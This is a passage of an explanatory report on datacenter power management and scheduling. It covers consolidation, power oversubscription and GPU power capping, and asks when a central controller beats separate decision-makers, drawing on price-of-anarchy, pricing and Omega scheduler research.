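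Barroso and Hölzle (2007), two Google engineers, wanted hardware designers to build servers whose power use follows their load. They reported that even an efficient server drew about half its full power while doing almost nothing. Over six months, more than 5,000 servers spent most of their time at 10 to 50 percent of maximum utilization, where they were inefficient. Switching some off was often impractical because Google spread users' data over many machines that all had to stay available, and because small background tasks kept the machines from sleeping. Barroso and Hölzle thought the servers they proposed could halve a datacenter's energy use and make power management software much simpler, or even unnecessary. If they were right, part of the case for a central power planner comes from a shortcoming of the hardware.

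Ordinary servers still have this shortcoming. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports that an idle Intel server drew 251 watts, 54 percent of its maximum, and an idle AMD server drew 66 percent of its own. AI chips are closer to the ideal. *Energy Calculus* (2026) reports that an Nvidia A100, a GPU released in 2020, draws 40 to 60 watts when idle and 300 to 400 at full load. The table applies the formula to ten machines at 20 percent load, using round figures for the GPU of 50 watts when idle and 350 at full load.

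| Machine | Ten machines on | Three on, seven off | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example server (100 W idle, 200 W full) | 1,200 W | 500 W | 58% |
| Intel server (251 W idle, 460 W full) | 2,928 W | 1,171 W | 60% |
| A100 GPU (50 W idle, 350 W full) | 1,100 W | 750 W | 32% |
| Proportional server (0 W idle, 200 W full) | 400 W | 400 W | 0% |

The GPU figures leave out the server around the chip, which also draws power when idle. They also include only two states, working and at rest. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a common third state, in which a GPU has a program loaded but does little with it. *The Joule Point* (2026) notes that a GPU uses the least energy per unit of work somewhere below its maximum power. Running a few GPUs at maximum power can therefore waste some of the energy saved by switching off the others.

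### Moving work as demand changes

Demand varies through the day, so a packing that was good at noon may be poor at midnight. Beloglazov and Buyya (2011) studied how to keep repacking virtual machines while they run. The project page of their lab, the CLOUDS Laboratory at the University of Melbourne, splits the problem into four decisions.

The system first looks for hosts that are close to overload and for hosts with so little work that it could move everything elsewhere and put them to sleep. The simplest test for overload is a fixed limit, such as 80 percent of the processor. But a host with a steady load can safely run fuller than one with an erratic load, so Beloglazov and Buyya's methods adjust to each host's recent history. The system then chooses what to move off an overloaded host. If the host is at 95 percent and the limit is 80, moving a virtual machine that accounts for 15 points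 is enough, and one with little memory is quick to copy. Finally, the system assigns the virtual machines it has chosen to new hosts, for instance by taking the largest first and putting each where it increases power use least. If no running host has room, the system wakes a sleeping one.

Beloglazov and Buyya simulated this with recorded loads from more than a thousand virtual machines on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. They report a large reduction in energy use with few breaches of the promised level of service. Ponto (2021), in *Comparison of workload consolidation algorithms for cloud data centers*, lists the number of machines in use, energy, overloads and moves as goals that often conflict, and points out that a system has to decide quickly to be useful.

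*No “Power” Struggles*, a 2008 paper by Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, estimated the savings by simulation, using load records from 180 servers at nine organizations. Consolidation alone reduced power by 48 percent on one type of server and 54 percent on another. Adjusting each server's processor speed locally, without moving any work, saved 23 and 4 percent. Together, the two methods saved 64 and 57 percent but reduced performance by 3 and 6 percent. When servers had to stay on, the combined savings fell to 23 and about 5 percent, roughly what local control saved alone. Most of the servers were lightly loaded, and consolidation saved less on busier ones.

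Consolidation doesn't necessarily need a central planner. A host can detect its own overload and choose which virtual machines to send away, and only finding a new place for them requires knowing about other hosts. In gossip-based consolidation, each server periodically contacts another at random, and the emptier of the two sends virtual machines to the fuller one, up to an agreed limit. Suppose each of the ten example servers runs one virtual machine that takes up 20 percent of its capacity, and the limit is 80 percent. When two such servers meet, one empties and can switch itself off. The process ends with three servers at 80, 80 and 40 percent, because any two servers below the limit could still move a virtual machine from one to the other. The three servers draw 500 watts, the same as under the central plan.

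When all virtual machines are the same size, gossip always ends with the minimum number of servers, though it may take many meetings. With unequal sizes, it can get stuck. In the packing example, one machine holds 3, 3 and 4, and the others hold 7, 7 and 6. No emptier machine has an item that fits onto a fuller one, so all four stay on. A planner with a view of all four can free one in three moves. This advantage shrinks when the items are small compared with the machines, because the gaps they leave are small too. Gossiping servers also have to account for limits that no pair can detect, such as the capacity of a shared circuit.

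### Controllers that work against each other

Datacenters usually have several programs managing power. Raghavendra and colleagues studied five. One slows a server's processor when its load is low. Three enforce power limits, one for a single server, one for an enclosure of servers, and one for a larger group. The fifth moves virtual machines onto fewer servers and switches off the empty ones.

Each of these programs is sensible alone, but they can counteract one another. The program that matches processor speed to demand may speed up a processor that the limit-enforcing program has just slowed down. In a test on one real server under sustained high load, running both programs made the server overheat and shut down. Consolidation can cause a slower failure by packing too much work onto some servers, which then hit their power limits and slow down. Their reduced performance can look like spare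 capacity, so the consolidation program sends them even more work.

The researchers compared five independent programs with five coordinated ones. On the first type of server, the independent programs reduced power by 72 percent and the coordinated ones by 64 percent. But the independent programs reduced performance by 12 percent, compared with 3 percent for the coordinated ones, and broke servers' power limits more often. On the second type, the independent programs reduced performance by 19 percent, compared with 6 percent, but broke the limits less often. An objective that counted only electricity would therefore favour the independent programs. Separate control was worse here because users also cared about speed and the operator about safety.

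Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that one central program doing all five jobs would solve the problem, but they rejected it as impractical because different companies sell the parts and each part has information that the others lack. Instead, they linked the programs so that each one adjusts a setting of the one below. For example, the program that enforces a server's limit now raises the target for how busy the processor should be, instead of changing the processor's speed itself. The speed-setting program then slows the processor to meet that target. Each server also stays within the lower of its own limit and the one it receives from above. The consolidation program needs approximate values for the limits, and without them the first type of server broke the limits more than four times as often.

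### Sharing a power limit

A datacenter can also waste power capacity by leaving it unused. *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer* (Fan, Weber and Barroso, 2007) put the cost of building a datacenter at $10 to $20 per watt of computing power, and the cost of electricity at about $0.80 per watt per year. Some of the waste comes from the bin-packing problem again. A 2,500-watt circuit can feed four 520-watt servers but not a fifth, so 17 percent of its capacity stays unused.

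Operators recover unused power by oversubscribing, or connecting more equipment than the supply could serve if everything peaked at once. Fan and colleagues studied groups of about 5,000 Google servers over six months. As in the ten teams' pool, the peaks did not all coincide. Some racks of 40 search servers reached 98 percent of their combined peak, while the whole group never went above 93 percent. In a real datacenter with a mixture of work, total power never exceeded 72 percent of the combined peak, so Google could have added 39 percent more machines.

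Sharing the supply accounted for most of this gain. If Google had also slowed machines down for up to 2 percent of the time, the gain would have risen only from 39 to 46 percent. But oversubscription risks demand peaking everywhere at once, and Fan and colleagues say that operators need a way to reduce power quickly if it does. As in the teams' pool, a person or an agreed rule then has to decide who gets less.

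*Dynamo* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2016) describes a system Facebook built for this. The company's datacenters deliver power through a tree of devices. A main switchboard rated at 2.5 megawatts feeds up to four smaller boards rated at 1.25 megawatts each, so together the smaller boards could draw up to twice what the main one can supply. Each device has a circuit breaker, and an overload of about 5 percent can trip a main switchboard's breaker in as little as two minutes.

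Dynamo has a controller for nearly every device in the tree. The lowest controllers read the power of each server every three seconds. When the total reaches about 99 percent of the device's limit, the controller brings the total down to about 95 percent by slowing servers, starting with the least important services and, among those, the servers that draw the most. Higher controllers read only the totals from the level below. Suppose a device with a limit of 300 kilowatts feeds two others, each with a planned share of 150. If one draws 190 and the other 130, the total is 20 too high. The upper controller limits the first device to 170 and leaves the second alone. The first device's own controller then selects which servers to slow.

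Over six months, Dynamo prevented 18 potential power outages. In one datacenter, it allowed Facebook to install 8 percent more servers on the same power supply. It also allowed some processors to run safely above their normal speed, which improved the performance of a search cluster by up to 40 percent. These results come from working datacenters, unlike most of the evidence on consolidation. They support giving one system authority over the whole power tree, but only in a narrow sense, since the upper controllers set limits without any information about individual servers. Facebook still wrote all the rules, including the order in which services lose power.

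How much an operator can safely oversubscribe also depends on what it knows about the work. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that Google gained 9 to 25 percent by slowing batch jobs during peaks. Microsoft can't see inside its cloud customers' virtual machines, and could at first oversubscribe by only about 6 percent. It doubled this to about 12 percent by predicting which virtual machines would tolerate a slowdown.

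### Power in AI datacenters

Engineers at Meta report that power has become the main constraint on large AI datacenters. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt cluster with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The engineers aim first to get as much computing as possible from a fixed supply of power, and second to save on the electricity bill.

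This objective leads them to run each GPU below its maximum power. Total output is the number of GPUs the supply can power multiplied by the speed of each one. Suppose a GPU draws up to 1,200 watts and needs another 400 for its share of networking, fans and other equipment. Lowering its limit to 960 watts reduces the total from 1,600 to 1,360, so the same supply can power about 18 percent more GPUs. If each one becomes 8 percent slower, the cluster still does about 8 percent more work. The 400 watts and the 8 percent slowdown are invented, but Ardestani and colleagues found that the best limit was 80 percent of the maximum. A user with a fixed number of GPUs would rather run each at full power, so separate users would be unlikely to choose this lower limit by themselves.

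Training a large model gives a stronger reason to coordinate. The GPUs work in steps, and none can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. Suppose 100 GPUs on one panel must cut their total power by 2 percent, and speed falls in line with power. If ten of them take the whole cut, each slows by 20 percent, and so does the whole job. If all 100 share it, the job slows by only 2 percent. Ardestani and colleagues found that letting GPUs and racks manage their own power didn't work for this reason. When a power device nears its limit, their system lowers the power limit of every GPU it supplies. Dynamo's method of slowing the heaviest users first suits servers that work independently, but in training it would make thousands of other GPUs wait.

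Running a finished model for users requires less coordination between servers than training does, because different servers can answer different requests. It also leaves more room for oversubscription, as *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes, because training uses nearly all the power provided for it. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) describes a system that manages power within a single server running this kind of work. The server's GPUs share a fixed limit of 4,800 watts, and the system shifts power between those that process users' prompts and those that generate the answers. Because the server stays under its own limit, the operator has less need for a complex system to monitor and control power across the datacenter.

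## When does minimizing waste require a single decision-maker?

Under ideal conditions, a single controller that sees everything and commands everyone can always do at least as well as several separate decision-makers, because it can order each of them to do what they would have done anyway. This is true whether the shared resource is machines, power, roads or money. How much better the controller does, if at all, depends on how the separate decisions affect one another and on what the parties can arrange without it.

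### The imitation argument

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. When several teams share a pool, each team's policy can use only what that team knows and can decide only about that team's work. Let S be the set of all such combinations of policies, and let C be the set of policies open to a single controller. The controller could gather the same information and give the same orders, so C contains every combination in S, along with many others. The lowest value in a set can't be higher than the lowest value in one of its parts, so

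least waste in C ≤ least waste in S ≤ waste under the policies the teams actually choose

The extra waste from separate control is the right-hand end minus the left-hand end. Part of it arises because teams can't act on what they don't know, even if they all want the same thing. The rest arises because they may settle on a worse combination than the best one in S.

Even people with identical goals can get stuck in a wasteful arrangement that neither can improve alone. Suppose an experienced technician can repair either of two broken machines, A and B, while a trainee can repair only A, and both want as many machines working as possible. If the technician is working on A and the trainee is idle, the trainee adds nothing by joining in. If only the technician changes plans and moves to B, one machine still goes unrepaired. They repair both only if the technician moves to B and the trainee takes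 over A at the same time.

*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much coordination helps in problems like this, where a task counts once however many agents work on it. It examines the outcomes that no group of up to k agents can improve by changing plans together. With 20 agents who can only move alone, the worst such outcome has half of the best possible value. If all 20 can move together, only the best outcome qualifies. The worst-case value never falls as k grows, because an outcome that no group of up to five can improve is also one that no group of up to four can improve.

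Agents can achieve some of this gain without coordinating. When Ferguson and colleagues gave each agent a different score to maximize, chosen to improve the group's outcome, the guarantee for agents who move alone rose from 0.5 to about 0.632. These are worst-case figures, and typical outcomes may be much closer to the best.

C contains S only under strong assumptions. Everyone has to agree on the objective, because a plan that is least wasteful by the controller's measure may be wasteful by a team's. Information has to reach the controller without using any resources, and orders have to arrive before the situation changes. The controller also has to find the best policy, which is NP-hard in general for the problems above, as it is for bin packing. Finally, people have to behave the same way under orders as they would when deciding for themselves. The Californian emergency doctors worked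 faster once they had their own beds and patients, and a controller that copied their assignments might not have got the same effort from them.

If central control added no overhead, the argument for it would apply to any two resources. It would justify one controller for two clusters, then for two companies, and eventually for the whole economy. The practical question is therefore how much waste separate control causes. Where it causes none, even a small overhead makes central control the worse choice.

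### When separate decisions cost nothing

Teams can minimize total waste without a single decision-maker if their decisions don't interact. Suppose one team's choice a affects only its own waste, W₁(a), and another team's choice b affects only its own, W₂(b). The total is W₁(a) + W₂(b), so it is lowest when each team minimizes its own waste. This holds even if the teams share a limit, as long as their combined use stays well below it.

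Separate decisions can also be optimal when the limit binds, if the users face the right price. Suppose a company has 80 machines for a research team and a web team. The research team's x-th machine is worth 100 − x dollars an hour, and the web team's y-th is worth 80 − 2y. A controller who knew both formulas would give research 60 machines and the web team 20, because one more machine would then be worth $40 to either team. If machines are treated as divisible, this split is worth $5,400 an hour in total, compared with $4,800 if each team gets 40.

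The company could instead charge $40 an hour per machine and let the teams decide how many to rent. Research keeps renting until another machine would be worth less than $40 an hour to it, so it stops at 60, and the web team stops at 20. The total is exactly 80, and neither team has told anyone what the machines are worth to it.

This works because a price splits the joint problem into separate ones. If p is the price, the total value minus a charge for exceeding 80 machines is

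[research value − p × x] + [web value − p × y] + 80 × p

Each bracket involves only one team, so each team can maximize its own. This technique is called dual decomposition. It reaches the joint optimum if the problem is convex, which here means roughly that teams can take any amount and that each extra machine is worth less than the one before.

Nobody has to know the right price in advance either. The company can start anywhere and repeat one rule:

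new price = old price + step × (demand − capacity), but never below zero

At a price of zero, the teams ask for 140 machines, 60 too many. With a step of 50 cents, the price rises to $30, then $37.50, $39.38 and $39.84, and soon settles near $40. With a step of $2, it jumps to $120, where nobody wants any machines, then falls back to zero and repeats this cycle forever.

Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, applied this rule to computer networks. Each link sets a price for its capacity and adjusts it using only the traffic on that link. Each sender receives the sum of the prices along its path and picks the sending rate that is best for itself. Solving the problem centrally would require knowing every sender's preferences and coordinating potentially all of the senders. Low and Lapsley proved that the links and senders reach the same optimum without central control if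 the price steps are small enough and the network doesn't change. They can even use outdated information, provided they keep updating at bounded intervals.

The internet's traffic control resembles this scheme. Many senders speed up gradually and slow down sharply when they detect congestion. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) studied generalizations of such rules for large networks and showed that the sending rates settle at an optimum for the whole network. The congestion signals act as prices. The lecture slides *TCP Congestion Control* interpret different versions of TCP, the internet's main rules for sending data, as maximizing different measures of value to the sender. But an ordinary congestion signal costs the sender no money, so a sender could ignore it and take more than its share. This kind of separate control therefore also depends on senders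 obeying, although they obey a common rule instead of a controller.

When users do pay, a large user may profit by understating what it wants. In the example, the research team could ask for only 40 machines. Total demand would then be 80 at a price of zero, and the team would keep the full $3,200 an hour its machines are worth. If it answered honestly, it would get $4,200 of value and pay $2,400, leaving $1,800. The deception costs the company $600 an hour, the same loss as splitting the machines equally. Milgrom and Watt (2025), in *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, note that participants in such markets gain from false reports only to the extent that they can affect prices. With hundreds of small teams, no team could move the price much.

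### Drivers who ignore each other

Separate control creates waste when people bear only some of the effects of their own use. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Every driver in a town has to reach the other side, either by a ring road that always takes one hour or by a bridge. The bridge takes half an hour if half the drivers use it, and a full hour if they all do. Since the bridge never takes longer than the ring road, everyone chooses it, and the average journey takes one hour. A controller would send half the drivers each way, so half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The same arithmetic applies to jobs that can go to a distant cluster with a fixed delay or to a nearby one that slows down as it fills.

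Separate control wastes a quarter of an hour per driver here. Computer scientists more often use a ratio, the price of anarchy, which for traffic divides the average travel time in the worst stable outcome by the lowest possible average. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). In the town it is 1 hour divided by 3/4 of an hour, or 4/3.

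Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any network, however large, if the delay on each road is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Their proof builds the controller's plan in two steps:

1. Take the routes that selfish drivers choose, and remove half the drivers from each. This turns out to be the best possible plan for half the traffic, and it costs at least a quarter of the selfish total.
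2. Add the other half of the drivers back in the best way. Each of them adds at least as much total delay as a selfish driver suffers, so this step costs at least half of the selfish total.

The controller therefore can't get below three-quarters of the selfish total. In the town, if half the drivers take the bridge, they contribute 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and sending the other half by the ring road adds 1/2, for a total of 3/4.

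The loss can be much larger if delays rise steeply. Suppose the bridge's travel time in hours is the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, so the bridge stays fast until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all use it and take an hour. A controller would send 21 percent of them by the ring road, cutting the average to about 17 minutes. With still higher powers, the ratio of the selfish average to the controlled one grows without limit. This matters for an optimizer that cuts idle capacity, because queues also lengthen sharply near full load.

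Interaction doesn't always cause a loss, however. If the delay on every road is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, selfish drivers choose the optimal routes. In real cities, the price of anarchy seems to be modest. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore.

Spare capacity also reduces the need for a single controller. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that when drivers choose routes selfishly, their total delay is no greater than the minimum a controller could achieve with twice as much traffic on the same network. So if a controller could keep total delay acceptable with double the traffic, the present traffic needs no controller. But an optimizer that cuts spare capacity makes coordination more valuable.

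When users of a shared resource make separate decisions, adding capacity can make the outcome worse. In an example by the mathematician Dietrich Braess, drivers choose between two routes, and each journey takes an hour and a half. The town then opens a shortcut between the routes that takes no time to cross. Every driver now has a reason to use it, the roads on either side of it fill up, and each journey takes two hours. A controller who chose every driver's route could never lose from a new road, because it could leave the road empty. But the town could also solve this problem by closing the shortcut, without directing anyone.

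### A toll instead of a controller

A toll can eliminate the loss on the bridge. If x is the share of drivers on the bridge, each additional driver takes x hours to cross and delays the others by a total of x hours. A selfish driver considers only their own crossing time. If the town charges a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time, taking the bridge is equivalent to x + 1/2 hours of travel and the ring road takes 1 hour, so drivers divide equally between them. The average journey takes 3/4 of an hour, the same as under the controller. If the town returns the toll money to residents, the toll itself wastes nothing.

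The town still has to know how much traffic slows as more cars use the bridge and what drivers' time is worth, but it doesn't have to know who is travelling or tell anyone which way to go. Whoever sets the toll does have some power over the bridge, especially if they can change the toll at will or keep the money.

A designer can sometimes reduce the loss by deliberately slowing roads instead of charging drivers, an approach examined in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012). On Pigou's two roads, this can remove the loss completely. For example, a gate could make the crossing take more than an hour whenever over half the drivers use the bridge. The threat would keep the other drivers on the ring road, so nobody would actually wait at the gate. For any two parallel roads, the best design of this kind guarantees a ratio of about 1.19 instead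 of 4/3.

### Machines that are either on or off

Simple prices can fail when a resource comes in large units or has a fixed cost. Electricity markets have long faced this problem, because a power plant costs money to start however little it produces. A server that draws 100 watts while idle has a similar fixed cost.

*Convex Hull, IP and European Electricity Pricing* (Madani, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. A factory wants 10 megawatts and would pay up to €300 per megawatt, while another buyer would pay only €10. One plant can supply up to 12 megawatts at €40 each, plus a start-up cost of €200. A second plant charges €100 per megawatt. The best plan is for the first plant to supply exactly 10 megawatts to the factory. That power is worth €3,000 to the factory and costs €600 to produce, a gain of €2,400.

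An operator couldn't produce this plan by announcing a single price and letting everyone respond, because supply would never match demand. Below about €57 per megawatt, the cheaper plant can't recover its start-up cost, so its owner would keep it off. Above that price, the owner would want to sell all 12 megawatts, but the factory needs only 10. At exactly that price, the owner would accept either option but would never choose to sell 10.

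Market operators commonly cover this loss with side payments. At a price of €40, the cheaper plant earns €400 and spends €600, so the operator pays it the missing €200. A price of about €57 makes the side payment smaller, because the plant then loses only €33 by producing 10 megawatts instead of its preferred amount. Madani and colleagues show that the smallest possible total of such payments equals the duality gap, a standard measure of how far prices fall short of supporting the best plan. The grid operator for the central United States approximates the prices that minimize these payments, according to *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016).

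*Pricing Short-Circuit Current via a Primal-Dual Formulation for Preserving Integrality Constraints* (2025) notes that side payments can make a market less transparent and leave newcomers unsure whether a plant would be profitable. Milgrom and Watt add that such payments can encourage producers to exaggerate their fixed costs. Side payments also bring back much of the central control that prices were supposed to replace, because the operator has to collect everyone's costs and work out the best plan before it knows whom to compensate.

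Milgrom and Watt propose charging buyers a fixed percentage more than sellers receive. In the example, the cheaper plant could produce all 12 megawatts at about €57 each, and the factory could pay 20 percent more, or €68, for each of its 10. The factory's €680 would cover the full payment to the plant, so nobody would need a side payment. The 2 surplus megawatts would be wasted at a cost of €80, about 3 percent of the possible gain. In a single-product market like this one, the surplus is always less than the largest producer's capacity, however many take part, so in a large market the loss is a tiny share of the total trade.

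The Shapley–Folkman lemma, a classical result in geometry, explains why size helps. Dey and Xu (2026) describe it in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*. A price may lead to an ideal plan that some users can't carry out, such as half-starting a plant. The lemma implies that the number of such users is at most the number of shared limits plus one. If a thousand teams share one limit, at most two of them are in this position, and rounding their shares up or down wastes little compared with the total. Dey and Xu prove that the gap between the ideal plan and the best workable one disappears entirely in large systems if users' costs change smoothly, but this result doesn't cover start-up costs, which jump suddenly.

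This helps when the shared limit is a total, such as machine-hours or kilowatts, but much less with packing. Each machine has its own processor and memory limits, so a cell of 10,000 machines has at least 20,000 shared limits. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) notes that the bound depends on how many limits bind. Many bind in a tightly packed cell, so the theorem offers little assurance that prices alone would lead separate teams to a good packing. Prices might still do so in practice, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss.

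### Bargaining and richer contracts

The factory and the cheaper plant can reach the best plan without an operator. A single price fails, but the plant could charge a fixed fee of €200 plus €40 per megawatt, and the factory would then buy exactly 10 megawatts. Any total between €600 and €1,000 would suit both, because the factory's alternative is the more expensive plant. A contract could also solve the packing example from the previous section, since the team with three small items would move them if someone paid it a share of the savings.

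Contracts become harder when many parties share one fixed cost. Suppose ten teams would each gain $30 from switching on an extra machine that costs $200 to start. Together they would gain $300, so the machine is worth starting. But a team that claims to gain nothing may avoid paying and still use the machine. If four teams do this, the other six will offer at most $180, and the machine stays off. A controller that knew the true gains would start it, but one that had to ask the teams would get the same false answers, unless its orders didn't depend on what they said.

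If the parties knew each other's costs, could write any contract and could negotiate for free, they would never settle for a wasteful plan, because a better one would leave savings for them to share. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument famous. It assumes much the same free information and computation that the imitation argument assumes for the controller. If the bargainers have these too, separate control adds no waste. A single controller is therefore strictly better only if, in practice, giving orders is cheaper, quicker or more reliable than reaching agreement.

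### Two controllers who know different things

Some losses occur even when everyone shares the same goal. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a problem in which two controllers share the goal of moving an object to a target position with little effort. The first has an exact reading of the object's position, but its adjustments take effort. The second can adjust without effort but has only a noisy reading of where the first left the object. A single controller with the exact reading could wait and make the whole correction without effort, but two separate controllers always use some effort or leave some error.

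Their best policies are also surprisingly complicated. In problems of this kind, the best rule for a single, fully informed controller is linear, with each adjustment proportional to the error. Witsenhausen showed that two controllers can do better with a nonlinear rule. For example, the early controller can move the object to one of two agreed positions, far enough apart for the late controller to tell which it is despite the blur, so that the movement also serves as a message. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, found variants in which rules that round positions this way beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

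Researchers still have no general formula for the solution. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) establishes exactly how small the penalty on the early controller's adjustments must be before linear rules stop being the best. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) traces the difficulty to the late controller not knowing what the early one saw, which makes the problem non-convex. Ordinary price methods are therefore not guaranteed to work here.

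Merging the two controllers would help only because it brings their information together. If the early controller could send its exact reading to the late one, they could stay separate and perform as well as a merged controller. A poor connection might not be enough, since Grover and Sahai argue that the core difficulty remains even when the controllers have another channel between them. A central controller would need a good connection too, and some local knowledge may be hard to send at all.

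### Conditions for a strict advantage

A single controller wastes strictly less than separate decision-makers when all of these conditions hold:

- **The decisions interact.** One party's choice changes what is best for another, or they share a limit that actually binds.
- **The parties don't reach the best plan by themselves.** They may ignore costs that fall on others, lack each other's information, or be stuck in a plan that they can improve only by moving together.
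- **No price, rule or contract closes the gap more cheaply.** This is most likely when jobs are large and indivisible, fixed costs are high, many separate limits bind at once, or a few big users can manipulate the price.
- **The controller's own costs are smaller than the remaining gap.** It has to gather the information, find a good enough plan and have people carry it out in time.
- **The controller pursues the objective by which the parties measure waste.** Otherwise it may save what it counts and waste what they care about.

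## Can several schedulers share one pool without losing the savings?

Decisions in a datacenter interact because two jobs can't use the same memory at once, but one scheduler doesn't necessarily have to make them all. Several schedulers could share a pool just as well if each could check what the others had taken and if conflicts took little work to resolve. Google tested this idea when it designed Omega. Meta started with separately run clusters and has joined them into larger pools.

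### Four ways to organize scheduling

Schwarzkopf and colleagues compare four designs. A monolithic scheduler places every job. Fixed partitions give each scheduler its own machines. In a two-level system, a central allocator offers free machines to several schedulers, and each decides what to run on the machines it receives. In a shared-state system such as Omega, every scheduler can choose from all the machines at any time.

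| Design | Machines a scheduler can choose from | Clashes between schedulers |
|---|---|---|
| One monolithic scheduler | All | None, because one scheduler makes every choice |
| Fixed partitions | Its own fixed set | None, because the sets don't overlap |
| Two-level offers (Mesos) | Those currently on offer to it | None, because the allocator offers each machine to one scheduler at a time |
| Shared state (Omega) | All | Possible, and the loser tries again |

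Google rejected fixed partitions without simulating them because they leave capacity unused. The Borg experiments support that reasoning, since splitting a cell increased the number of machines needed.

Mesos avoids fixed partitions by constantly changing which machines it offers each scheduler, and it divides them using a rule called dominant resource fairness. But while a scheduler is considering an offer, no other scheduler can use the machines in it. In the 2012 version that Google studied, an offer could include every free machine. If 1,000 machines were free and a scheduler took a minute to place one job with 20 tasks, other schedulers could use only the machines that running jobs released during that minute. A Mesos scheduler also has no information about machines outside its offer, so it can't work out whether to displace a less important job elsewhere.

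### An Omega transaction

Suppose an Omega scheduler for long-running services has to place three tasks that need 6 cores each. It copies the cell's master record and spends ten seconds choosing machines 3, 7 and 9, which each have 8 free cores. Meanwhile, another scheduler puts a 4-core batch task on machine 7. When the first scheduler submits its plan, the software that manages the master record finds only 4 free cores on machine 7. It accepts the tasks for machines 3 and 9 and rejects the one for machine 7. The scheduler then takes a fresh copy of the record and looks for another machine for the rejected task.

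Under optimistic concurrency control, each scheduler works as if no other will use the same machines, and the system checks for clashes only at the end. Mesos takes the pessimistic approach and uses locks.

The details of the check affect how often schedulers have to redo work. Some jobs can't start until every task has a place, so their schedulers can submit a plan that Omega must either accept in full or reject. When Schwarzkopf and colleagues applied this rule to every job in a simulation, the number of clashes roughly doubled. They also tried a cruder check that rejects a placement if anything on the machine has changed, and clashes increased two- to threefold. In the example, this check would have rejected the task on machine 7 even if the batch task had needed only 1 core.

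### How often do schedulers clash?

The researchers built two simulators using records from Google clusters in May 2011. They used the simpler one, which generated artificial jobs with realistic sizes and durations, to compare the monolithic, two-level and shared-state designs. The other replayed real jobs through much of Google's scheduling code, but could simulate only Omega.

In the simpler simulator, Omega had one scheduler for batch jobs and one for services. Together they placed all the work, and average waits were about as short as with a monolithic scheduler that had a fast track for batch jobs. The Mesos design failed to place some jobs even after 1,000 attempts, because the slow service scheduler kept nearly all the free machines locked.

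Schwarzkopf and colleagues then divided the batch work of one large cluster among up to 32 schedulers. Clashes became more common as they added schedulers, but each scheduler had less to do, which made up for the repeated work. In a poster, they describe 32 schedulers handling ten times the normal workload as "still viable".

The more realistic simulator produced more clashes, partly because some jobs can run only on certain machines. On the same cluster, when the service scheduler needed about ten seconds per job, its jobs averaged more than one clash each. These clashes made the scheduler about 40 percent busier, and it missed Google's target of keeping waits to 30 seconds or less. Clashes did little harm when the scheduler made decisions faster. The researchers don't expect the design to cope easily with hundreds of schedulers, because each one has to keep its copy of the record up to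 date.

These results cover waiting times and how busy the schedulers were, not how many machines each design needs, which the Borg experiments measured. The simpler simulator also started with clusters only about 60 percent full, and clashes are more likely when free machines are scarce. *Eventually-Consistent Federated Scheduling for Data Center Workloads* (Thiyyakat, Kalambur and colleagues, 2023) simulated a related system, Megha, in which several schedulers hold slightly outdated copies of the whole record and a local manager checks each placement. The managers rejected more placements as the load approached full capacity. Removing idle machines therefore makes it harder for separate schedulers to avoid clashes.

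### Why not leave everything to one scheduler?

A scheduler is itself a server with a queue. In the simulations, a typical decision took a tenth of a second plus 5 milliseconds per task, so scheduling a job with 100 tasks took 0.6 seconds. But Google's scheduler could need tens of seconds to spread a service's tasks so that they would survive various failures. If five batch jobs arrive every second, a single 20-second decision leaves 100 of them waiting.

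The two kinds of work also justify different amounts of scheduling effort. More than 80 percent of the jobs in Google's records were batch jobs, many of them short, and a quick, rough choice of machine is good enough for them. Services used 55 to 80 percent of the resources, and many ran for over a month, so a better placement could be worth a longer search. A monolithic scheduler can treat the two differently, but the batch jobs still have to wait while it works on a service.

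Google's main reason for designing Omega was the difficulty of changing its existing scheduler, not speed. The scheduler had become so complicated that engineers found it hard to add new policies, and some users had come to depend on details of how it worked.

To test whether Omega would make new policies easier to add, Schwarzkopf and colleagues built a scheduler for MapReduce, a Google system that splits large calculations among many workers. Users had been choosing the number of workers partly by guesswork, and often picked 5, 11, 200 or 1,000. The new scheduler used the common record to find idle machines across the cell and added workers where they would help, without needing authority over the other schedulers. In simulations, 50 to 70 percent of MapReduce jobs could benefit, and with the most generous policy about a fifth ran at least three to four times as fast, though the simple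 model used probably exaggerates the largest gains.

### What Omega's schedulers have in common

Omega's schedulers share the machines, the master record, the rules on allocations and the scale of priority. A scheduler with enough priority can take machines that another scheduler has already claimed.

No single scheduler controls where tasks run in the cell, but Google owns the machines and sets the priorities. It can also limit how much each scheduler claims, and it monitors the results. It could take back some control by making the software that guards the master record reject more claims. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Google keeps formal authority over the whole cell and gives the schedulers real authority over where tasks run. Omega is good evidence that one program doesn't have to make every decision, but weak evidence that sharing would work among parties with no common owner. Rival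 companies using the same rules would each have a reason to mark all their work as urgent.

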